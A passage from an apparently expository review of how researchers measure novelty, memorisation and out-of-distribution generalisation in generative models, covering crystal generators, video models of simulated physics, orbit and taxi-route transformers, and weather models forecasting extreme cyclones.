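2. A program pairs the generated crystals with the training crystals so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. If the sets differ in size, it can split a crystal's weight among several partners.
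3. Each pair receives a penalty that depends on the distance x between the partners, and the average penalty is the score.

The penalty is

ω(x) = M(τ − x) if x < τ, and x − τ if x ≥ τ

The penalty is zero at the distance τ and grows in both directions. If τ is 0.2 and M is 9, a near copy at a distance of 0.02 has a penalty of 9 × 0.18 = 1.62. A crystal at 0.25 has a penalty of 0.05, and one at 1.2 has a penalty of 1.

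Hagemann and colleagues base τ on a rule from research on image generators. The rule treats an example as memorised if its nearest training example is at most a third as far away as its second nearest. They choose the τ that best reproduces this rule using only the distance to the nearest training example. To calculate M, they split the training set in two, pair examples across the halves, and divide the share of pairs further apart than τ by the share closer than τ. If one pair in ten is closer than τ, M is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

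The pairing in step 2 detects a generator that repeats a handful of training crystals. Each of its outputs is at distance zero from the nearest training crystal. But each training crystal can pair with only one output, so any further copies must pair with other crystals, which may be far away.

In one test, Hagemann and colleagues used real held-out crystals in place of generated ones, and the score worsened almost linearly as they swapped in training crystals. In another test, they shifted the atoms at random. Large shifts worsened the score, as they should, but the smallest shift slightly improved it because the penalty for memorisation fell faster than the penalty for low quality rose.

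Hagemann and colleagues also scored six generators. CDVAE, which had the highest novelty score in Negishi and colleagues' work, came last because its crystals were so far from the training set. ADiT came first, ahead of the real held-out crystals. No generator should score better than real data. They suspect that ADiT memorises crystals without reproducing them exactly, which their measure doesn't fully detect.

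Another weakness arises when the same feature space is used to measure both quality and memorisation. A crystal that moves away from the training data to avoid the memorisation penalty then incurs the quality penalty. *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* (Hagemann, Ueltzen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a later version of the method. It measures quality with features from a network that predicts energies and forces, and memorisation with features like those of the first version. It sets a separate threshold for each by pairing training crystals with held-out ones.

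With this version, they examined generated crystals after a simulation had let the atoms settle into a nearby arrangement of lower energy. Quality generally improved, but memorisation often increased too. To some extent, then, the generators seem to produce known materials with the atoms slightly out of place. A simple distance measure would count that displacement as novelty.

### Holding out whole classes

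These measures all give a distance, but they do not show whether unfamiliar samples belong to a meaningful new kind. Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçı (2016), in *Out-of-class novelty generation*, tested this by withholding a known kind of image, letters, from training and checking whether generators could produce it anyway. They trained nearly 1,000 small generators on handwritten digits and drew 1,000 images from each. They then counted the images that a separate classifier, trained on both digits and letters, labelled as letters with more than 95% confidence.

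They judged by eye the output of the 20 models that did best on a score combining this count with the variety of the letters. Twelve produced letters, none produced digits, and 8 produced noise or shapes that weren't symbols. Among the 20 models that best fitted the digits, 17 produced digits and none produced letters. Choosing models by their fit to the training distribution, which is the normal practice, had excluded the ones that produced letters.

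So generators can produce members of classes absent from their training data, but the evidence for this is limited. Most of the images were neither digits nor letters, and a classifier picked out the letters. The researchers also used their knowledge of letters to choose 20 models out of 1,000. And letters share strokes with digits (a classifier trained only on letters read many 6s as bs), so much of the result may come from recombining strokes in the training data.

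Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018) followed up in *Spurious samples in deep generative models* by testing whether a model could cover all the digits and nothing else. They trained 187 autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then restore it, and gave them unseen digits and handwritten mathematical symbols. The first model that could restore 99.5% of the digits could also restore about 30% of the symbols. The first that failed on 95% of the symbols could restore only about 60% of the digits. In this family of models, covering the rarer digits meant also covering images that were not digits. However, restoring a symbol is easier than generating one, and the result may not hold for larger generators.

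### Distance as a predictor of error

People care about distance partly because they expect errors to grow with it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much they can grow. It applies to classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Let S be the training distribution, T the distribution of test cases and H the class of rules from which the learner chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

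ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH(U_S, U_T) + 4 √[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

Suppose the task is to predict from a ball's speed whether it will leave the screen before the clip ends, and the correct answer is yes for speeds above 3. H contains all rules of the form "yes if the speed exceeds t". Training speeds are spread evenly from 1 to 4, and test speeds from 2 to 5.

- ε_T(h) is the rule's error rate on test cases, which researchers want to know, and ε_S(h) is its error rate under the training distribution.
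- d̂_HΔH is the divergence between the two distributions, estimated from unlabelled samples U_S and U_T. To find it, take two rules from H and compare how often they disagree in training with how often they disagree in testing. The divergence is twice the largest such difference. The rules "above 4" and "above 5" never disagree in training but disagree on a third of the test balls. No other pair shows a larger difference, so the divergence is 2/3 and half of it is 1/3.
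- The square-root term allows for the luck of the draw. Here m′ is the number of examples in each sample, and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For these rules d is 1. At 95% confidence, the whole term is about 0.19 for samples of 10,000 and 0.02 for samples of a million.
- λ is the lowest total error, training plus test, that any single rule in H can achieve. It is zero here because the rule "above 3" is always right.

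With very large samples, a rule that makes no errors in training can therefore be wrong on at most a third of the test balls. These are the balls faster than 4, for which the training data do not determine the answer. If the test speeds ran from 5 to 8, half the divergence would be 1 and the bound would allow an error on every ball. A learner that had found the rule "above 3" would still be right every time, so a large distance allows errors but does not by itself make them likely.

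Researchers can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell training examples from test examples. If the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is zero, and the more reliably it separates them, the larger the divergence. This requires no labels. Estimating λ does require labels from the test distribution, because λ can rise when the law changes. If the balls roll through syrup, for example, some that used to leave the screen may stop short, and no single threshold suits both worlds. λ is then above zero even if the speeds, and so the divergence, haven't changed, which means that comparing inputs cannot reveal the difference.

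The bound is of little numerical use for large networks. With a VC dimension of a million and samples of a million examples, the square-root term alone exceeds 20, while an error rate can never exceed 1. The bound is also for classification, so applying it to generated video would require a different measure of error.

### The answer depends on the features

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined more than 700 tests that count as out of distribution by common rules of thumb. In a typical test, they took a database, removed every material containing a certain element, trained a model on the rest, and had it predict the energies of the removed materials. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

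The tests were surprisingly easy. On one database, a neural network achieved an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the removed elements, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. To find out why, Li and colleagues mapped the materials in feature space and estimated how densely the training data covered the region around each test material. With magnesium removed from the training data, 76% of the magnesium materials still lay in well-covered regions. But when they removed oxygen, 87% of the oxygen materials lay outside such regions, and R² for those materials was close to zero.

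Li and colleagues also revisited a test in which models train on materials with at most four elements and then predict those with five or more. Earlier researchers had described success on this test as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the test materials lay inside the training domain, so the models were mostly interpolating. More training data steadily reduced the errors in this test, but when they held out hydrogen instead, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error five times larger.

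Magnesium is absent from the training data but lies inside the training domain because of how these models describe elements. Most of them receive properties such as an element's place in the periodic table, which put magnesium near elements they had seen in training. If each element were described only by an arbitrary symbol, magnesium would be equally unlike all the others. A language model that read text descriptions of the crystals did worst in most of these tests, and Li and colleagues suggest that treating elements as arbitrary symbols is a possible cause.

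There are two reasons to be careful with their maps. They compressed the features to two dimensions, and Balestriero and colleagues had shown that such compression can make new points look like interpolation. The neural network's features also came from the model under test, so a region may look familiar partly because the model handles it well. However, the pattern also appeared with features designed by people, which placed 93% of materials containing elements from the fifth row of the periodic table inside the domain. Coverage predicted the average error reasonably well but was much less reliable for individual materials.

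The right features depend on the purpose. Hagemann, Ueltzen and colleagues trained their second version to treat chemically similar elements as nearly interchangeable, since chemists can already find new crystals by swapping such elements. They cite an analysis by Negishi and others, which found that most of the chemically valid and nearly stable crystals from current generators either duplicated training crystals or could be obtained from them by such swaps.

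For pictures, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got very similar results from two different classifiers. But features that record where things are in the picture worked considerably worse than features that mostly ignore layout, presumably because two photographs almost never match in layout. For a generated world, the features that record position might work better, because a ball's exact position shows whether it obeys the law of inertia.

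### The answer depends on the reference data

Adding examples to the reference data can shorten the distance from a generated sample to its nearest example, but can't lengthen it. The distance computed from part of the training set is therefore an upper limit on the distance computed from all of it. If researchers find a near copy in that part, they have shown that the sample isn't new, but if they don't, there may still be one in the rest of the training set.

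Hagemann and colleagues scored crystals for memorisation that earlier researchers had made by replacing atoms in known materials. The reference set contained only part of the large public database those materials came from. They detected almost no memorisation after a single replacement and gave two likely explanations: replacing one atom changed their features enough for the material to count as new, and many of the original materials were missing from the reference set.

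Outsiders often can't confirm that any particular image or video was in a commercial model's training set. They can compare the output with a public collection instead, but the score then isn't even an upper limit on the distance to the training data, because the model may never have trained on the nearest match. They also can't be sure that the real examples they use for comparison were held out of training.

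### What a measurement should report

A novelty score is hard to interpret unless researchers state which reference data they used, how those data relate to the real training set, and which features they compared. They should also apply the same distance measure to held-out real examples, and separately measure whether the output is correct. Repeating the comparison with a second reasonable set of features shows how much the result depends on the choice of features. If the claim is about a model rather than one sample, they also need to measure how varied the model's outputs are.

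For a neural simulator, it helps to measure the input and the output separately. Suppose a model trained on the 300 clips receives three opening frames of a ball at 5 units. The nearest training speed is about 1 unit away, 200 times the average for held-out clips. Three possible continuations would give these results:

| Final speed of generated ball | Distance of input from training speeds | Distance of output from training speeds | Error in speed |
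|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The second row shows how reversion appears in these measurements. The output lies much closer to the training data than the input does, and the speed is wrong.

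## Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation in worlds with known laws

In a paper presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kang and colleagues used simulated worlds to test whether video models learn physical laws or only the look of their training clips.

### A world of coloured balls

They made their clips with Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games. In the simplest set, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. In the other two, balls of different sizes collide head-on without losing energy, and a ball flies sideways and falls under gravity. Training speeds ran from 1 to 4 units and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in a world 10 units wide. The out-of-range tests changed the speed (below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6), the radius (0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2), or both. Each clip has 32 frames and lasts 3.2 seconds. The model receives the first three frames.

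The video model combines a compressor, which turns each clip into a smaller set of numbers, with a diffusion model, which generates such sets. The compressor had already been trained on ordinary pictures and videos, but the diffusion model started from scratch, so it learned about motion only from the simulation. Kang and colleagues checked that the compressor wasn't causing the errors. When they compressed and restored real clips of the single ball, the error in its measured speed rose only from 0.0099 to 0.0105.

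They trained diffusion models with 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips.

### More clips and larger networks

Inside the training range, larger networks and more training clips both reduced error. For the ball at constant speed, the average speed error fell from 0.022 for the smallest network with the fewest clips to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter network with 3 million clips. Real clips measured the same way have an error of 0.010, because working out a ball's position from its pixels is slightly inexact, so the larger network had almost no room left to improve.

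The same large network's average error outside the range was 0.427, about 35 times as high as inside it. A ball that is too slow by this much throughout the clip ends up about 1.2 units from where it should be, which is roughly its own radius. Neither more clips nor a larger network made a consistent difference. The middle-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the number of clips rose from 30,000 to 3 million, and a still larger network, with 456 million parameters, brought no improvement. In the collisions and falls, errors were also at least about ten times as high outside the range as inside it.

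The figure of 0.427 is an average over balls with unfamiliar speeds, unfamiliar sizes, or both, so it doesn't show how the error grows with distance from the training data. If a model replaced every speed between 4.5 and 6 with 4, the fastest in training, its average error on those balls would be 1.25. So the model could have reverted completely to training speeds on some balls and not at all on others, or partially on most of them.

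It also isn't very surprising that more clips failed to help, since all 3 million came from the same range of speeds. When a company scales up a commercial model, it usually collects videos of new things as well as more videos of old ones. The experiment shows that volume alone doesn't produce extrapolation, but it doesn't rule out that scaling could.

Extra information about the starting state didn't help either. Kang and colleagues gave one version of the collision model the balls' initial states as numbers and gave another a description in words. Inside the training range, neither did better than the version with frames alone. Outside it, the numbers made the errors slightly larger and the words made them much larger. Kang and colleagues suspect the network overfitted to the particular numbers and phrases in training.

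### Gaps in the training speeds

Kang and colleagues studied interpolation by removing the middle of the speed range from the training data. In the most extreme case, all training balls had speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4, and the test balls had speeds in between. The generated balls tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two training bands, which violates the law of inertia. As the researchers narrowed the gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. It also improved when they put back a small band in the middle of the gap while keeping the total at 200,000 clips, so the improvement came from the speeds the clips covered, not the number of clips.

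This is probably the study's clearest evidence that generalisation comes in degrees. The law was the same in every version, and the missing speeds always counted as out of distribution. Only the distance to the nearest training speed changed, and accuracy changed with it.

The collision experiment gave a rather different result. When two balls with masses m₁ and m₂ and velocities v₁ and v₂ collide without losing energy, the first ball leaves with velocity

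v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂)

Kang and colleagues plotted each pair of initial speeds as a point in a square, cut one or more smaller squares out of the training data, and tested the model on the missing points. Where training data surrounded the hole, the errors were small and comparable to those inside the training region. They note on their project page that this held even for a very large hole. The errors were large for points outside the convex hull of the training speeds.

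Lying inside the hull of the training data doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. In the missing-speed experiment, a ball at 2.5 units lies inside the hull of the training speeds, but the model still got it wrong when the gap in those speeds was wide. The collision rule also isn't easier than the single-ball rule. With the masses fixed, the outgoing velocity in a collision is a weighted sum of the incoming ones, while a single ball's outgoing speed equals its incoming speed.

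A more likely reason is that a square hole removes only combinations of speeds from the training data. If collisions in which both balls move at about 2.5 units are missing, the data still include collisions in which either ball moves at 2.5 and the other at a different speed, such as 1. The network has trained on every speed for each ball, so predicting the missing collisions is partly recombination. In the experiment with one ball, the missing speeds did not appear anywhere in the training data.

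### New combinations of objects

Kang and colleagues tested recombination more directly in PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulator in which objects fall, roll and knock into each other. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, including jars, bars and standing sticks. There are 70 such combinations, which they called templates. They kept ten templates for testing and trained their largest network on 6, 30 or all 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips per template. The network received only the first frame, in which everything is at rest. Ten people then judged, on first impression, whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

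| Training templates | Training clips | Implausible videos, familiar templates | Implausible videos, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The six templates in the smallest set already included every pair of object types, so the network had been trained on interactions between each kind of object and every other kind, but two-thirds of its videos of new templates were still implausible. The test was much easier with 60 training templates. Each template has 16 neighbours that differ from it by one object, and at most nine of a test template's neighbours can also have been reserved for testing. Every test scene therefore shared three of its four objects with at least seven training templates.

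Network size mattered here, since the 89.5-million-parameter network produced 24% implausible videos after training on 60 templates. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data. That seems right, although each new template added another 100,000 clips, so variety and volume increased together. The judges also assessed only plausibility, so a jar that tipped convincingly in the wrong direction would pass. Between 6 and 60 templates, the share of implausible videos fell by 57 percentage points, but a standard measure of how closely the frames resemble the true ones rose only from 0.943 to 0.951. How large the improvement looks therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

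The models could also combine whole events. In one training set, half the clips showed a blue square sliding past a stationary red ball, and the other half showed the red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. When the test frames showed both objects moving, the model continued both motions correctly. In another set, some clips showed two balls colliding and others showed a red ball bouncing off a wall. The model combined these events in sequence. After a collision near the wall, the blue ball bounced off the wall correctly, although no blue ball had done so in training.

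This had limits. When Kang and colleagues left the red ball out of the bouncing clips in the training data, it sometimes vanished after a collision in the generated videos. They think the network was drawing on those bouncing clips, which had no red ball.

### Copying the nearest case

The vanishing ball fits their general explanation, which they call case-based generalisation. They argue that a network given an unfamiliar input imitates the training clips most similar to it rather than applying a rule.

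Kang and colleagues trained a network on videos of balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested it on speeds of 1 to 2.5. When all the training balls moved from left to right, the generated balls did too, but they moved too fast. When the researchers added mirror images of the training clips, so that some balls moved from right to left, a slow ball would occasionally reverse direction just after the three opening frames, although no ball in the training set did so.

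A network that copied the nearest velocity would not do this, because a ball moving right at 1 unit is 1.5 units from the slowest rightward ball in training and 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. If the network does copy its nearest case, it must measure nearness in some other way. The mirror images also changed the type of test. If we count leftward speeds as negative, the training data now cover −4 to −2.5 and 2.5 to 4, and the slow balls fall in the gap between. The output went to one side or the other, much as it did in the experiment with the missing middle speeds.

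To find out which features count most towards a match, Kang and colleagues compared them in pairs. For example, they trained a network only on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames with a blue ball or a red square. The blue ball immediately turned into a square, and the red square became a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so colour took priority over shape. When they trained on small red balls and large blue ones, the balls in all 202 tests kept their colour and changed size. Further pairings gave the order, from most to least important, as colour, size, velocity and shape. The order stayed the same when they replaced the compressor with one from another video model.

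These failures are hard to blame on ambiguous training data. Colour perfectly predicted shape in training, but objects also kept their shape in every clip, and the opening frames showed the shape.

The order seems less fundamental. Kang and colleagues suggest that it reflects how many pixels have to change. Recolouring a ball alters nearly all its pixels, while turning it into a square alters only a few near the edge. They tested this with a blue ball and a red ring, because turning a ring into a ball changes many pixels. Colour no longer always took precedence over shape, and a red ring could turn into either a red ball or a blue ring.

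The copying was also weaker when the training data covered ranges of values. The extreme version of the size and velocity test used only two sizes and two speeds. With continuous ranges, the model kept both the size and the speed of most test balls, even in combinations outside the training data, and drifted only at the extremes. But colour still interfered with speed. After training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, the model made slow blue balls move much too fast. A control model that saw only red balls predicted their speeds accurately, which suggests that the conflict with colour caused the error. Copying the nearest case therefore describes the worst failures well, but a network that copied whole clips couldn't have kept so many new pairs of size and speed.

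### Small networks and plain scenes

These networks are small by current standards and were trained only on coloured shapes. A person who predicts that a ball will keep rolling has watched thousands of things move, so it may be unfair to expect a network to learn the law of inertia from one narrow band of speeds. Kang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch because nobody can tell what a pretrained model's training data already included.

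They also ran one test with a pretrained model, further training Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available model trained on internet videos, on the ball moving at constant speed. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own 89.5-million-parameter network. If anything, pretraining made the results worse here. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between internet videos and their simple simulations. The further training may also have overwritten some of what the model had learned, so this single test can't settle whether pretraining helps.

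Some errors come from limited image resolution rather than a failure to learn the laws. If a ball and a gap differ in width by less than a pixel, no model can predict from the frame whether the ball will fit through. This could explain some wrong outcomes in the crowded scenes, but not a lone ball that changes speed on an empty screen.

### Worlds controlled by actions

Kang and colleagues' models predict video without being given any actions, but a neural simulator for robots also has to predict the effects of actions. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in eight simulated environments in *ACWM-Phys*. They trained a separate diffusion model with about 200 million parameters for each environment, in most cases on just under 2,000 recordings. Each model receives one opening frame and a list of actions, such as the movements of a robot's joints, and generates the resulting video.

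The table shows their results by type of shift. The error is the average squared difference between generated and true pixels, with more weight on the pixels that change during the true video, multiplied by 1,000. The last column, calculated here, is the shifted error divided by the familiar one.

| Task | Shift | Familiar error | Shifted error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | New positions near the table's edge; more cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 | 0.7 |
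| Stack cubes | New directions for the stack | 10.93 | 13.40 | 1.2 |
| Two-link arm | Goals in corners left out of training | 5.63 | 8.89 | 1.6 |
| Seven-joint arm | Goals in a larger workspace | 13.45 | 53.80 | 4.0 |
| Pour water | Much more or much less water | 11.81 | 14.21 | 1.2 |
| Push sand | More grains or new layouts | 6.22 | 15.54 | 2.5 |
| Move cloth | New cloth sizes and starting positions | 63.68 | 93.67 | 1.5 |
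| Push rope | A rope of 3.1 m, after 2.0 to 2.8 m in training | 2.61 | 12.86 | 4.9 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the task matters more than the type of physics. The model did well on tasks with simple shapes and a few control values, such as pushing cubes or moving the two-link arm, and did worst on the seven-joint arm and the cloth. They take this as a sign that the model relies on visual patterns and hasn't fully learned the physics.

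But the ranking depends on whether the increase in error is absolute or relative. The arm and the cloth have the largest absolute increases, but the rope has the largest relative increase, because the model was so accurate on familiar ropes. The shifts also differ in size. The commands to the seven-joint arm covered a range about a third wider than in training, whereas the range for the two-link arm was only about a sixth wider. Some of the difference between the arms may therefore come from how much Xue and colleagues widened each range.

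Pixel errors are also harder to interpret than errors in speed. The error is lower on the shifted cube test than on the familiar one, presumably because the shifted scenes are easier to draw. The shifted error was also lower for the cloth when Xue and colleagues let the two grippers move separately and gave the model commands for each. The plain pixel error on shifted scenes fell from 23.8 to 6.9, compared with 12.9 on familiar scenes. The more informative actions evidently helped, but a test set on which the model does better than on familiar cases is an odd measure of distance from the training data.

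In the videos, cubes occasionally disappeared from unfamiliar scenes, sandpiles shrank, and some of the water disappeared. The seven-joint arm moved plausibly but consistently ended up in the wrong place. In each case, the video looked reasonable but showed a slightly different event from the one it was supposed to show.

Unlike Kang and colleagues, Xue and colleagues found that larger networks helped more outside the training distribution than inside it. Increasing the network from 200 million to 800 million parameters reduced the plain pixel error for the seven-joint arm by 19% on familiar movements and 32% on unfamiliar ones. For the cloth, the reductions were 7% and 16%. This is compatible with the results for the balls. The arm's test movements overlap a good deal with those in training and go only somewhat beyond them, and a larger network may make better use of the overlap. Even for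 the largest network, the error on unfamiliar arm movements was nearly four times the error on familiar ones.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The slow balls and missing cubes exposed a lack of general rules by producing bad predictions. A model can also predict very well without having the rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, showed this with planets, a case in which the history of science offers a comparison. Kepler could predict where a planet would go because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Newton later found the law that explains the ellipses and much else besides:

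F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet would not move.

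These new solar systems came from the training distribution, so good predictions couldn't show whether the network used Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. A network that already computed forces to predict orbits should need very few examples, but this one predicted forces poorly.

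They then repeated this with the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance between the bodies. As a check, they gave a very simple method the true positions, velocities and masses, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times.

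The odd formulas are best taken as evidence that the answers followed no simple law, since the network is unlikely to have been calculating the cosine of a cosine. The comparison also slightly favours the simple method, which received the masses directly. Each planet in these simulations is so light that its path contains almost no information about its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two known forces from every test system, and in the test on our own solar system they rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

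A smaller test used the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newer models have since surpassed all three, and none of the three had further training for the task, so the results are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

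### Kepler's networks and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the result depends on two design choices. The first is how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, and that it represented a circular orbit as a set of fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

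They therefore used ordinary decimal coordinates. At first this made long predictions much worse, because small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs.

The second choice is how much of the past the network can use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

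r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion and the last is the pull of gravity. Two past positions are enough, and a network that has only two needs something like the gravity term to predict well. When Liu and colleagues limited a network to two positions, they could read the force from its internal numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When they gave it 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read off the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network with the long memory had become Kepler, and the one with the short memory Newton.

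The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force, but it doesn't repeat the test the earlier network failed, which was to use the force in a new task. Vafa and colleagues had warned that finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network relies on it. The setting was also simpler, with a single planet, a fixed time step and a sun that always had the same mass.

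The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because fitting a curve to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two points. Choosing between the networks by their accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore favour the one that represented the force less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in radically new situations, but this claim most needs testing. Fitting an ellipse is also a general method, and a network that did it properly would work for an orbit larger than any in training. It would fail if a second star came close, a case that Newton's law can handle.

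### Taxi routes and detours

In the earlier *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a good predictor has to leave its usual path. They trained transformers on directions for journeys between places in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of moves such as north or south-east. The network never saw a map, but all the moves came from a real one with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

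One network was trained on the shortest taxi routes between pairs of places. For pairs it hadn't seen together, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues tested whether it had learned a coherent map by giving it two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. The same onward journeys are possible after either route, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The network passed this test only 10% of the time.

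They also drew the map that a network's routes implied. The map from a network trained on random journeys had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors weren't just occasional mistakes in using an accurate map.

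For the detours, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one, always leaving a route to the destination, and let the network continue. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid, by the probability of a detour at each move.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with randomly altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
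| Random journeys | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop at 1% is more serious than it looks. Judging by the size of the training set, a typical route has about 40 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move leaves about two-thirds of such routes with no detour. The 69% that stayed valid may be mostly these routes. If so, a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail, even though it had found almost every shortest route.

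A detour keeps the taxi on familiar streets but creates a new combination of place, destination and preceding moves. Shortest routes never include a position one block off the route, so the network trained on them had no examples of recovering from one. Random journeys contain plenty of these examples. The network trained on random journeys also had more data and more parameters than the shortest-route network, but these can't be the whole explanation. The network in the middle row was just as large and had over ten times as many routes as the first, yet it was the least robust of the three.

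The same thing happened with the board game Othello. When Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on two networks, the one trained on tournament games failed immediately, while the one trained on randomly generated games continued almost perfectly. Good players avoid most possible positions, so their games are a poor guide to the rules.

Yet even the network trained on random journeys had an incoherent map, and it treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time. It still handled detours well, so broad training data can apparently make a model robust, at least to detours of this kind, without giving it an accurate picture of the world. When Vafa and colleagues always substituted the legal move that the network had ranked lowest, its success rate with detours at 75% of moves fell from 74% to 51%.

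Systems that learn to control machines can also succeed without modelling their environment accurately. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examined three systems that predict a compressed description of the future instead of a video, using tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Two of the systems often scored well even though their predictions were inaccurate only a few steps ahead. For one of them, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that had learned which actions earn a high score and planned with the predictions alone. When the system had learned from pixels, its score fell sharply on two of the three tasks. The removed parts had been compensating for poor predictions, which the original score did not reveal.

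## Forecasting storms stronger than any in the training data

A weather model has to extrapolate when a storm is stronger than any in its records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strong tropical cyclones from a weather model's training data, then had it forecast some of the strongest storms of recent years. They use *gray swan* to mean a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain nothing like it.

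A tropical cyclone is a rotating storm that forms over warm ocean, called a hurricane in the Atlantic and a typhoon in the western Pacific. Meteorologists rank the stronger ones from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. Lower air pressure at the centre also means a stronger storm. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa).

### Five training sets

The model, FourCastNet, takes the values of 20 atmospheric variables around the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Sun and colleagues chose it because its code was public and it costs much less to train than newer models. Their data came from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for the years 1979 to 2015. They prepared five versions:

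- the full data
- the data without any snapshot in which pressure fell below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, which removed a quarter of the total
- the data without a random quarter of the snapshots, none of them containing a strong tropical storm
- the data without strong storms in the tropical western Pacific
- the data without strong storms in the tropical North Atlantic.

The version with data removed at random is a control, because a network might forecast badly just from having less data. It is as small as the version without strong storms and has the same mix of seasons, but it keeps every strong storm. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version from different random starting values, 25 networks in all. Training each network took about a week on four processors.

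In ERA5, a Category 3 storm has a central pressure of roughly 988 hPa, and a Category 5 storm roughly 970 hPa. These categories describe storms as they appear in ERA5, which understates the winds of real cyclones. The test storms were the 20 from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues used each of the five networks to forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

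### Forecasts that fell back

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. The networks trained on the full data, and those trained with data removed at random, forecast this intensification about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

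In a SIAM News article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give Lee's pressure in ERA5 as 960 hPa. The lowest tropical pressure in the training data was 988 hPa, so the storm was 28 hPa below the training minimum, but the forecasts went less than 8 hPa below it.

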